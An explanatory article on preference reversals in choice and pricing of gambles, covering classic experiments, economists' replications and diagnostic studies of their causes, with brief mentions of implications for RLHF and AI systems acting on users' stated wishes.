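# Preference reversals and whether people construct their preferences when asked

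## What would it mean for a preference to be constructed rather than reported?

A preference reversal occurs when two ways of asking about the same options produce opposite rankings, though they ought to produce the same one. The best-known example uses two gambles. One offers an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 casino chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offers a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. A woman who may play only one picks the safer gamble. An experimenter then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each gamble if she owned it, and she names a higher price for the one she turned down.

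The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic presented this pair of gambles to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in a study they published in 1973, and many answered as she did. Researchers usually call the gamble with a high chance of a modest prize the P-bet, and the one with a low chance of a large prize the $-bet. Both are worth nine chips on average, so a person could sensibly rank them in either order, but it is puzzling that she ranked them in both.

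Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed the research that followed and argued that people often form a preference while answering. Other researchers think that a stable preference, measured with noise, could account for much of the pattern. The dispute matters to anyone who acts on another person's answers, such as a physician asking for consent or an AI system carrying out a user's wishes. A more careful question will get closer to an existing preference, but if the question helped form the preference, whoever asked it has partly determined the instruction they then follow.

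### The ordering that choice theory assumes

Economists generally use "preference" for an ordering of options, which they require to be complete and transitive. A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options x and y, she prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. Someone whose preferences meet both conditions could rank any finite list of options from best to worst, with ties, and number them on a utility scale u, where u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B.

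Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, took preference as the basic concept and built the utility function to reflect it, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* recounts. Older writers had thought of utility roughly as an amount of satisfaction that causes a person's preference ordering. In the later sense of utility, if a person has no ordering over two careers, there is nothing for the numbers to represent.

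Tversky and Kahneman (1986) describe the common argument for transitivity, the "money pump", in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with A again, but with less money.

The woman with the two gambles seems to be in a loop of this kind. Suppose she asks $2 for the P-bet and $4 for the $-bet, and each price is exactly as good to her as the gamble. Then $2 is as good as the P-bet, she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, and the $-bet is as good as $4. By transitivity she prefers $2 to $4, which is absurd. Slovic sets out the same derivation in general form. Either her preferences really do run in a circle, or her prices and her choice do not express the same ordering, or both. Completeness and transitivity do not cover the second case, because they are conditions on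 the ordering itself and do not require it to come out the same however one asks for it.

### Invariance to the procedure, the description and the other options

*Procedure invariance* is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference order. Psychologists call a way of asking an elicitation, and the form the answer must take (choosing, pricing, rating, or filling in a missing value) the response mode. Slovic compares the principle to finding the heavier of two objects by weighing them against each other on a pan balance or one at a time on a sliding scale. Both methods identify the same object as heavier. Choosing between two gambles is like using the pan balance, and pricing each gamble is like using the sliding scale, but with gambles the two methods often produce different preference orders.

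*Description invariance* is the principle that people's preferences should not depend on how the same options are described. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate its failure with a 1982 experiment by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky on lung cancer treatments. Some respondents read how many of every 100 patients would survive. With surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation therapy, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Other respondents read the same statistics as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Of the 217 people who read about survival, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of the 336 who read about deaths. The effect was as large among experienced physicians as among clinic patients. Because each person read only one version, the experiment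 shows that the wording affected the group's choices but not which individuals would have switched.

The remaining condition, *independence from the option set*, is that the order of two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, describe this as an assumption of standard choice theories that a large experimental literature contradicts. Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, report that the attractiveness of x compared with y often depends on whether a third option z is present, and that enlarging the set can even increase the share of people who pick an option that was already in it. Such a change is an option-set effect. A shopper violates the condition if adding z leads her to switch from x to y, unless she learns something new about x or y from z. Switching from x to z because z is better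 does not violate it.

Tversky and Kahneman regard description invariance as harder to give up than transitivity. Several theorists have built theories of rational choice without transitivity, but a theory that let wording decide what a person should do would hardly count as one. Tversky and Kahneman also point out that theorists rarely state the principle, because they build it into how they write down the options.

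Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions of a problem as equivalent if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. This criterion is easy to apply to survival and mortality rates, since anyone who can subtract from 100 can turn one into the other. It is harder to apply to prices. A seller who habitually opens above her real minimum is bargaining, and she doesn't mean her figure to be what the gamble is worth to her. An experimenter who wants to show that procedure invariance fails therefore has to make sure that the two questions are equivalent.

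### Three umpires and two testable claims

In 1990, Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old baseball story to illustrate the possible views of preference, and Slovic opens his review with it. Three umpires are discussing how they call pitches. One says, "I call them as I see them." Another says, "I call them as they are." The third disagrees with both: "They ain't nothing till I call them."

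Tversky and Thaler compared three views of values to three baseball umpires. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist as body temperature does, and people read them as best they can, possibly with some bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them, which corresponds to the view that people commonly construct their values while stating them. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preference reversals fit the third view best.

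This position is less extreme than the story can make it sound. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must build specific preferences from more basic values. Slovic is likewise writing about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A person may have a firm and lasting dislike of losing money and yet not already have a ranking of two gambles she has never seen.

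Much research rests on what can be called the readout assumption, that an answer reports a preference that existed before the question, apart from random error. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988, first published in 1980), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein described a belief of this kind as "an article of faith" among students of value and choice. It holds that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that elicitation procedures are "neutral tools" for getting at them. The three researchers worried that when people do not know what they want, or have difficulty working it out, the procedure can strongly shape the answer and make it look more coherent and more extreme than any view those people held beforehand. The rival claim is that people form the preference while answering, from whatever considerations the task brings to mind. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory,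 Lichtenstein and Slovic compared a survey designer to an architect on this view, and to an archaeologist on the older one.

The two claims make different predictions when one person both chooses between the bets and prices them. Under the readout assumption, her choice and her prices should agree except for slips, which should not systematically favour the $-bet. If choosing and pricing are equally error-prone, people who choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet should be about as common as people who do the opposite. If one task is noisier, the expected proportions change, and the noise explanation of reversals uses this fact. Under the constructive claim, the disagreements should lean one way, and a researcher should be able to predict the direction from the tasks alone. Because a price is a sum of money, naming one draws attention to the size of the prize, so the $-bet should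 do better in pricing than in choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic made this prediction first and then built pairs of gambles to test it.

Asking the same question twice is a much weaker test. A person who constructs her preference from the same considerations each time will give the same answer, so consistent answers to one question are compatible with either claim.

On the body-temperature view, people have a preference before they are asked, but their reports of it can be systematically biased. A thermometer that always reads a degree high will always differ from an accurate one in the same direction, yet the patient still has a temperature. One-sided reversals are therefore evidence against the readout assumption as stated above, but they do not by themselves show that there was no prior preference. To tell a biased report from a constructed preference, a researcher would have to test whether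 a ranking inferred from a person's choices and prices, with a fixed correction for each, also predicts her ratings and trades. If it does, she had a preference and the methods of asking were biased. If each new method needs its own correction, assuming a prior preference explains little.

### Construction, error, change of mind and having no opinion

"Constructed" has more than one meaning in this literature, and Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, distinguish two. In the first sense, a preference is constructed if it varies with context. They argue that all preferences are constructed in this sense, since context affects nearly every part of judgement and choice. In the second, a preference is constructed if the person calculates it at the time, which is a matter of degree and depends on her goals, mental resources and experience. A calculated preference need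 not vary with context. Most people remember 7 times 8 and have to work out 17 times 24, but the product they work out does not depend on who is asking or how. Similarly, a person could calculate a preference afresh on every occasion and always get the same result. Procedure invariance is threatened only when people calculate a preference and the form of the question affects the result.

Random error could also explain a preference reversal. A person might misread a probability, or get distracted and name the wrong figure. Such errors vary in direction, so averaging over many repetitions of each task reduces their effect. A difference caused by the way people construct their answers would remain after averaging.

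A change of mind is a real shift from one preference to another, which is different from constructing a preference when asked. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper about how AI systems influence what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use separate axioms for preferences changing over time and preferences being constructed through interaction. Hunger, for instance, changes how people evaluate risks, and aging changes what they care about. Someone whose preference has changed should give the same new ranking however she is asked, until it changes again. The two are harder to distinguish when the asking itself causes the change. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that choosing can raise a person's opinion of the option she took and lower her opinion of the one she rejected, mostly when her initial preference was weak. But that effect cannot explain the answers of the woman with the gambles. She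 chose the P-bet before she priced the gambles, so the effect should have raised her price for it, yet she put a higher price on the other one.

Constructed preferences are hardest to distinguish from having no opinion at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several political issues people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many of them had no attitude to measure. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. In their account, a person who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting has a non-attitude, because a greeting offers almost nothing to have a preference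 about. A preference is constructed when the material raises real considerations that can legitimately be weighed in more than one way, so the answer gives partial information about what the person cares about. They concede that the two categories overlap a good deal.

Having no opinion is also different from being indifferent. An indifferent person ranks two options as exactly equal, which completeness allows, and she should prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. Someone with no ranking of two careers may be just as unable to choose after a small rise in one of the salaries. People who price and choose between gambles differ from both. They prefer winning to losing and larger wins to smaller ones in every response mode. But on the constructive account, they may lack a settled rate at which to trade a better chance of winning against a bigger prize.

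## Do people put a higher price on the gamble they turned down?

Lichtenstein and Slovic expected to find preference reversals because they had already noticed that people weigh the features of a gamble differently when they price it than when they choose. In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (1968, reprinted in 2006), they studied gambles with one winning and one losing outcome, which have four features: the probability of winning, the amount to win, the probability of losing and the amount to lose. People relied mainly on the probabilities when they chose between gambles or rated how attractive each one was, but mainly on the amounts of money when they named a price for buying or selling one. Their prices followed the amount to win most closely if they liked the gamble, and the amount to lose if they disliked it.

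A researcher might therefore design two gambles that people would rank one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. Suppose the P-bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the $-bet offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their expected values, or average results over many plays, are $3.95 and $3.94. Someone who chooses by probabilities will take the P-bet, and if she sets prices by payoffs, she will ask more for the $-bet. She would have no such reason to make the opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher.

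### Three experiments with students

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the prediction three times in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between gambles in pairs, did other work for about an hour, and then saw the gambles again one at a time. For each gamble, the student imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price he would sell the ticket for. Nobody played the gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the results for six pairs, and no gamble appeared in more than one pair.

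The students chose the P-bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the $-bet in 88 per cent of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the P-bet, and 144 never made the opposite reversal. On average, the students' selling prices were $3.56 above expected value for the $-bets and 7 cents below it for the P-bets. People have little room to overprice a P-bet, since few will ask more than $4 for a gamble that pays at most $4.

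There is good evidence that the students were not indifferent between the gambles. If they had been, they would have chosen more or less at random, and it would not be surprising if they later put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. To check for this, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students after each choice how strongly they preferred the gamble they had picked, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average was 2.94, and 65 per cent of the students never used the lowest rating. Students who chose a P-bet felt about as strongly when they later priced it lower than the other gamble (an average of 3.10) as when they priced it higher (3.06). However, a person could also feel strongly about a preference she had formed a moment earlier.

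In the second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for each gamble. People generally ask more for a gamble they own than they would pay for one they don't, so Lichtenstein and Slovic expected buying prices to reduce both the overpricing of $-bets and the number of reversals. Both fell, and the average buying price of a $-bet was slightly below its expected value. Reversals also became less lopsided, although 46 of the 66 students whose answers they analysed still made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. The drop is awkward for expected utility theory, which allows no reversals with selling prices, where they were more common. It does allow some with buying prices, because a person who pays for a gamble is a little poorer when she plays it, which can change how she values the outcomes.

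The second experiment used 49 pairs of gambles, enough to compare what influenced choices with what influenced prices. Students chose the P-bet 73 per cent of the time when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34 per cent of the time when the P-bet did. These differences in losses had no such effect on prices. The larger the ratio between the two prizes, the more students put a higher price on the $-bet (a correlation of .55 across the pairs), but the ratio had almost no relation to how many chose the P-bet (−.03). The probabilities varied too little among these pairs to have a visible effect. The pair that produced the most reversals combined a large difference in prizes with a larger loss on the $-bet, and 40 of the 66 students reversed on it.

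The third experiment was designed to get the most careful answers possible. Fourteen male undergraduates took part one at a time and played the gambles for points, which the experimenter converted into between 80 cents and $8 at the end. Each student went through the choices three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier choices and invited him to change his mind, since his final answer would decide which gamble he played. The student then priced each gamble three times, again with a reminder before the last round.

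Lichtenstein and Slovic gave students a reason to price honestly by using a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964. The student states his lowest selling price, and a roulette wheel then determines an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the gamble for the amount of the offer. Otherwise he plays it. Suppose the gamble is worth 400 points to him. If he asks for 500 and the offer is 450, he misses a sale he would have welcomed. If he asks for 300 and the offer is 350, he has to sell for less than the gamble is worth to him. Because he cannot influence the offer, he does best to state what the gamble is worth to him.

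Six of the fourteen students reversed every time they chose a P-bet, and five more sometimes did. The table gives the rates for all three experiments.

| Experiment | Price | Stakes | P-bet choices followed by a higher price for the $-bet | $-bet choices followed by a higher price for the P-bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (173 students) | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second (66 students) | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
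| Third (14 students) | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment makes it hard to attribute the reversals to haste or a misunderstanding of the task. It is weaker evidence about the effect of paying people, because it had only fourteen students, who were both trained and paid. The lower rate of reversals than in the first experiment could be due to the training, the payments or chance.

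### Gamblers in Las Vegas

College students playing for a few dollars may not behave like people who gamble with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens Casino, as they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, an early version of their 1973 casino paper. A professional dealer ran the game with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Each player bought 250 chips, chose what a chip was worth (5, 10 or 25 cents for everyone who finished), and played for one to four hours. Forty-four people completed 53 games. Seven of them worked as dealers in the city, and the others included a mathematician, an Air Force pilot and a sheep rancher. The largest win was $83.50 and the largest loss was $82.75.

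Slovic reports that players offered the pair with prizes of 12 and 79 chips chose the two gambles about equally often, but about 88 per cent of them set a higher selling price on the $-bet. Among those who had chosen the P-bet, the figure was 87 per cent, so knowing a player's choice barely helped predict which gamble he would price higher. Over all ten pairs of favourable gambles, players put a higher price on the $-bet after 81 per cent of their P-bet choices, and a higher price on the P-bet after 10 per cent of their $-bet choices.

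The casino game also included unfavourable gambles, which Lichtenstein and Slovic made by turning wins into losses and losses into wins. They did this to test two mundane explanations of the high prices for $-bets. Players might ask too much because they think a seller always should, or because they enjoy playing and a high price makes a sale less likely. A player has to pay the dealer to take away an unfavourable gamble, so either motive would lead him to offer too little, most of all for the $-bet with its large possible loss. But if people start from the large loss when they price such a gamble, they should offer too much.

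As predicted, in 85 of the 112 cases where players chose the unfavourable $-bet over the P-bet, they then offered more to get out of the $-bet. The opposite reversal followed 46 of the 236 P-bet choices. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out 182 of the 530 responses to unfavourable pairs. In most of those, the player treated the $-bet as worth having and the P-bet as something to pay to avoid, the reverse of the predicted order of prices.

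### A student who would not change his answers

After the third laboratory experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the fourteen students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter showed them how she could use their answers to take their points, and two refused to change anything.

In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein questioned a student about two gambles. The P-bet gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. The $-bet gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. Each of the three times he chose between them, he had taken the P-bet. He had also priced each bet three times, putting the P-bet at 400 points every time and the $-bet at 500, then 650, then 550. He explained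 that 550 was about a third of the prize and that his chance of winning was about one in three, but he didn't mention the possible loss. When Lichtenstein asked why he had priced the P-bet lower although he would take it "every time", he said that 400 was as high as he could go.

She then proposed a series of trades. At the start, she owned both gambles and he had only his points.

| Trade | Why he agrees | His points so far |
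|---|---|---|
| He buys the $-bet for 550 points | He has said it is worth 550 | −550 |
| He swaps the $-bet for the P-bet | He would rather play the P-bet | −550 |
| He sells the P-bet for 401 points | He has said it is worth 400 | −149 |

After the third trade, Lichtenstein again owned both gambles and was 149 points ahead without having played either. As long as the student stood by his answers, she could repeat the trades. This is the money pump that critics of intransitive preferences describe. The student realized what was happening at the second trade ("I'm losing money") and agreed that his pattern of answers "ain't so good".

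Even then, he did not want to change any of his answers. He was sure about choosing the P-bet and about its price. He could have made his answers consistent by cutting his price for the $-bet to 399 points, but he said he would be doing that "just to make myself look rational", because he would not really sell the gamble for that. He would not have been happier playing the $-bet either. Lichtenstein gave up and said she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

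The pump is less powerful than it looks because it depends on the first trade, in which Lichtenstein treated the least the student would accept for the $-bet, 550 points, as a price he would pay. In the second experiment, the students' buying prices for $-bets were far lower than the selling prices in the first. If this student would have paid only 380 points, Lichtenstein could not have profited by repeating the cycle. She could still have led him into one bad deal by his own standards. If he had started with the $-bet, he would have swapped it for the P-bet and sold that for 401 points, less than the 550 he had demanded for the $-bet.

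Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call people irrational for reversing their preferences. Starting from the prize and adjusting downwards is a quick way to price a gamble, and it may work well enough, since hardly anyone arranges trades to exploit it.

### Economists try to get rid of the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that the results, if they held up, would undermine the theory of choice that economists rely on. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments they designed to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. One was that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, whereas economists ran Grether and Plott's own study.

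Grether and Plott's main worry was that people with little to gain might use crude rules to save effort, as Braga (2003) explains in *Preference Reversal*. Most of the earlier gambles were imaginary, and even in the third experiment of 1971 the students did not know what a point was worth until the end. Grether and Plott therefore gave one group a flat $7 and let the other play for real dollars, using the pairs of gambles from the 1971 experiment with real stakes.

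Grether and Plott paid each participant for only one decision, picked at random at the end. If they had paid for every gamble, a participant might have taken more risks in later gambles because she expected to collect on the earlier ones. Her choices and prices could then have differed because she expected to have more money. Grether and Plott also let participants say that they were indifferent between two gambles, so that nobody had to invent a preference.

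Reversals remained common. When people in the flat-payment group chose the P-bet, they put a higher price on the $-bet 56 per cent of the time. In the group playing for real money, the figure was 70 per cent. Grether and Plott concluded that real stakes had made the effect stronger.

A second experiment tested whether bargaining habits caused the reversals. People asked for a "minimum selling price" might start high out of habit, even when a random device makes the offer and haggling is useless. Grether and Plott instead asked participants for the exact amount of money that would leave them indifferent between it and the gamble. The reversal rate changed very little, so bargaining habits could not be the main cause.

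Braga accepts that the effect survived but questions whether it grew. Grether and Plott divided the number of predicted reversals by the number of P-bet choices, and real money also made people choose the P-bet less often: 36 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent in the other group. Braga worked out the rates in two further ways. (He left out ties, so his percentages for P-bet choices are slightly higher than the originals.)

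| Reversals as a share of | Flat payment: predicted | Flat payment: opposite | Real gambles: predicted | Real gambles: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the relevant gamble | 59% | 11% | 73% | 13% |
| Cases in which the relevant gamble had the higher price | 39% | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| All answers | 29% | 6% | 26% | 8% |

As a share of all answers, predicted reversals became slightly less common with real money. As a share of prices, the usual imbalance between predicted and opposite reversals disappears. With real stakes, participants seldom priced the P-bet higher, and in almost half the cases where they did, they had chosen the $-bet. No single row of the table is the correct one. Counting reversals as a share of choices makes sense if choices express what people want and the bias lies in the prices, but that is disputed. Grether and Plott did establish that predicted reversals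 still outnumbered opposite ones by about three to one when participants played for real money, could say they were indifferent, and had no reason to bargain.

### Raising the stakes

Other economists thought Grether and Plott's stakes were low enough for participants to be careless, since the gambles had expected values of less than $4. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) multiplied the amounts by 100 and used play money denominated in Swiss francs. The 84 participants shared 2,000 real francs in proportion to their winnings, an average of about 24 francs each. They reversed after 45 per cent of their P-bet choices, compared with 67 per cent for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's study. By Braga's count the fall is smaller, from 29 to 23 per cent of all answers. Making one gamble in a pair clearly better than the other reduced reversals only slightly, and the difference was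 not statistically significant.

Participants in an earlier experiment had told Robert Reilly (1982) that they did not believe the money was real, so he put $4 on each person's desk at the start, then added winnings to it and subtracted losses from it. He also raised the possible losses and told some participants the expected value of each gamble. Reversals became less common but remained frequent. Some people who knew the expected values still reversed, so trouble with the arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation.

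The economist Glenn Harrison pointed out in 1994 that inconsistent answers cost participants almost nothing, even in studies with real payments. He calculated from Reilly's data that the average loss was 0.64 cents per decision. Only one decision in eighteen would count, so the loss was about 12 cents for a decision that did. On this view, the participants were behaving sensibly, because working out an exact price was not worth the mental effort.

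Braga replies that nobody can observe how much money an inconsistent answer costs, because that depends on what the gamble is really worth to the person. Harrison appears to have taken the participant's price for the P-bet as an upper limit on the true worth of the $-bet, which gives the smallest possible loss. If the $-bet is worth less than that limit, the real loss could easily be four times as large. Harrison's own experiments give his argument mixed support. When he made the P-bet's expected value $1 higher than the $-bet's, reversals of both kinds fell from 45 per cent of answers with the usual pairs to 10 per cent. But $1 was between 26 and 79 per cent of what the $-bets were worth, and anyone will choose and price consistently when one gamble is sufficiently better than the other. When he kept the gambles the same and doubled the expected cost of misstating a price, the reversal rate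 hardly changed.

*Preference Reversals* (2010), by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, poses a more serious challenge. It reanalyzes existing data and agrees that incentives change the total rate of reversals little. But when the incentives reward people for telling the truth, choices and prices agree more closely across the group as a whole, and a model of stable preferences plus error fits the data as well as any model could. Individual reversals still occur, but the analysis offers error as an explanation for them.

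### Arbitrage, auctions and practice

Participants can learn from a money pump that their answers conflict, which higher stakes alone don't show them. Several economists have built money pumps into experiments. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, put participants with inconsistent answers through trades like the ones Lichtenstein had proposed to the student. Knez and Smith (1986) let people trade the gambles with one another in an experimental market. Reversals occurred in both studies, according to Slovic, so trading or arbitrage alone is not enough to prevent them.

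Repeated losses had a much larger effect. Chu and Chu (1990) put participants through a losing cycle each time they reversed, then repeated the tasks. The participants soon stopped reversing, as one would expect. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, find it more interesting that the lesson carried over to gambles the participants had not seen before. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson even carried over to imaginary gambles whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People avoided reversals mainly by lowering their prices for $-bets. In a later study, Cherry and Shogren got similar results by explaining money pumps with examples, without taking anyone's money.

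These experiments show that people can learn to avoid reversals, but not that their new answers are closer to what they want. The student in Lichtenstein's interview knew which number would stop the money pump but thought it was wrong. A participant who loses money every time she reverses has good reason to give such a number even if she thinks it is wrong. Loomes and colleagues add that ordinary life offers few chances to learn this way. Outside the laboratory, a transparent money pump is usually a scam, and people protect themselves by ignoring offers from strangers.

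A market without forced losses would be a better test, and Cox and Grether (1996) ran one. Participants priced gambles in repeated auctions, in which the person asking the least sold her gamble at the second-lowest price asked. Over the rounds, reversals became less frequent and, more noticeably, less lopsided. Loomes and colleagues suspect that the auction itself caused part of this. The second-lowest price is lower than what most sellers ask. If sellers who are unsure of a gamble's worth are influenced by the last market price, they will gradually ask for less, and prices for $-bets will drop the most because they start higher. Reversals would then fade without anyone having corrected a mistake. Cox and Grether's data are consistent with this, since participants tended to ask for more after seeing a high market price and less after a low one.

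Loomes and colleagues therefore ran auctions in which the middle price set the market price. Each of 175 students traded two gambles, a 19 per cent chance of £18 and an 81 per cent chance of £4, for six rounds as a seller and six as a buyer, then chose between them. Judged by first-round selling prices, 49 students made the predicted reversal and 10 the opposite one. By the sixth round the numbers were 42 and 19, so the imbalance had shrunk but the total had gone from 59 to 61. The numbers based on buying prices hardly changed, from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12. The students did learn something from the market, since the gap between their buying and selling prices narrowed considerably over the same rounds, but most of the reversals remained.

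Practice in these auctions taught people about prices but not about the gambles, which nobody played until the end. Harold Lindman had reported in 1971 that prices moved closer to choices by the sixth time people went through his experiment, and more recent studies suggest that seeing the gambles played also helps. Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, repeated one of Grether and Plott's pairs with 77 people. Before making any decisions, 42 of them watched the experimenters play each gamble ten times. Leaving out ties, 7 of the 26 people who watched and then chose the P-bet put a higher price on the $-bet, compared with 9 of the 16 who chose the P-bet without watching. The groups are small, but the rate fell by about half without any penalty for inconsistency. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* likewise reports that playing the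 gambles out, even for no money, shifts people's answers towards a pattern that stable preferences and random error could produce.

When the gambles are played seems to matter. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) played them after each round of decisions, so participants saw the results of gambles they had just chosen or priced. According to Kim and Hoffman, people who had chosen the $-bet then priced it below the P-bet, perhaps because they had watched it lose while they owned it. This is the opposite of the usual reversal, and it became more common with feedback. Plott has argued that practice and feedback help people discover preferences they already have, but in this experiment feedback made some people inconsistent in a new way.

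## Why do choosing and pricing produce different orders?

A choice and two prices cannot show what caused a preference reversal. The student whom Lichtenstein interviewed may have had circular preferences, or consistent preferences that one of his prices misstated. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished these possibilities by asking two more questions about each pair of gambles.

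### Circular preferences or misleading prices

Suppose a person's preferences are transitive and each price is exactly as good to her as the gamble. A reversal would then mean that she prefers a smaller sum of money to a larger one. So either her preferences are not transitive or procedure invariance fails. If they are transitive, at least one of her prices conflicts with her choices. She overprices the $-bet if she would rather have her stated price in cash than play the bet, and she underprices the P-bet if she would rather play the bet than have her stated price in cash. Slovic points out that these labels only compare prices with choices and do not imply that her choices show what she truly prefers.

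Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, added a sure sum of money, X, to each pair of gambles. Participants chose between the two gambles and priced each one, as usual, and also chose between each gamble and X. The informative cases are the reversals in which X fell between the two prices. Suppose a woman chooses a 97 per cent chance of $4 (the P-bet) over a 31 per cent chance of $16 (the $-bet), but prices them at $3.50 and $5. If X is $3.85, her prices imply that she would choose X over the P-bet and the $-bet over X. Her actual choices can match both implications, one or neither.

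| P-bet or X? | $-bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of 620 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $-bet | Intransitive preferences | 10.0% |
| X | X | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| P-bet | $-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| P-bet | X | Both | 18.4% |

In the first row, her prices agree with her choices, but her choices are circular. She prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to X, and X to the P-bet. In every other row, her choices fit a single order and at least one price conflicts with it. People overpriced the $-bet in 84 per cent of the cases. If they had chosen at random whenever X was on offer, each row would contain about a quarter of the cases, so circular choices were less common than chance would predict.

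### Regret theory needs the circle

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had proposed in 1983 that reversals come from regret. In their theory, a person compares what she would get from an option with what she would have got from the alternative, and large differences count for more than their share. Such preferences can run in a circle. Suppose the roll of a die decides what each of three options pays:

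| Die shows | $-bet | P-bet | Sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $28 | $15 | $10 |
| 3 or 4 | $0 | $15 | $10 |
| 5 or 6 | $0 | $0 | $10 |

Suppose also that she squares each difference and takes the option with the larger total. The $-bet beats the P-bet by $13 in the first row (169) and loses to it by $15 in the second (225), so she takes the P-bet. The $-bet beats the sure sum by $18 once (324) and loses to it by $10 twice (200), so she takes the $-bet. The P-bet beats the sure sum by $5 twice (50) and loses to it by $10 once (100), so she takes the sure sum.

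Her true prices would then be above $10 for the $-bet and below $10 for the P-bet, so she would reverse without mispricing either bet. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) note in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* that regret theory produces reversals only through intransitive choices of this sort. It can therefore explain the tenth of cases in the first row of the diagnostic table, but not the rest.

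### Paying people for the order of their prices

Some economists had attributed reversals to the way earlier experiments paid people. Under the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, a random offer decides whether a participant sells a gamble or plays it, so naming a price amounts to choosing a two-stage lottery. If all offers between $0 and $10 are equally likely, a participant who asks $3 has a 30 per cent chance of playing the gamble and a 70 per cent chance of receiving between $3 and $10. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra argued in 1987 that the best price for her to ask might differ from what the gamble is worth to her, unless her preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, with everything else equal. Charles Holt had made a related argument in 1986 about paying for one decision picked at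 random. On either view, people could have transitive preferences, state them accurately, and still appear to reverse.

Tversky and his co-authors used an *ordinal payoff scheme* to avoid this problem. Instead of selling gambles, a participant played the one she had priced higher if that pair of prices was selected to count. She only had to put the higher price on the gamble she preferred, without working out exactly what each was worth. Karni and Safra's explanation does not apply here because there is no random offer. The decision that counts is still selected at random, so a person who violated independence might reverse on purpose to get an even chance of playing either gamble. But the opposite reversal would give her the same chance, so Holt's argument does not explain why one kind of reversal is more common than the other.

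A drawback of the scheme is that participants lost nothing by naming prices that were all too high, provided the prices were in the right order. Such prices do not produce reversals, so this drawback cannot explain the effect away. It does make the study stronger evidence that the order of prices was wrong than evidence about which price was wrong. Slovic reports that Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce (1990) supported the diagnosis with a somewhat different method. Bordalo and colleagues add that reversals are significantly less common when experimenters infer a gamble's cash value from choices between it and sure sums, without asking anyone to name a price.

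### A model in which the task sets the weights

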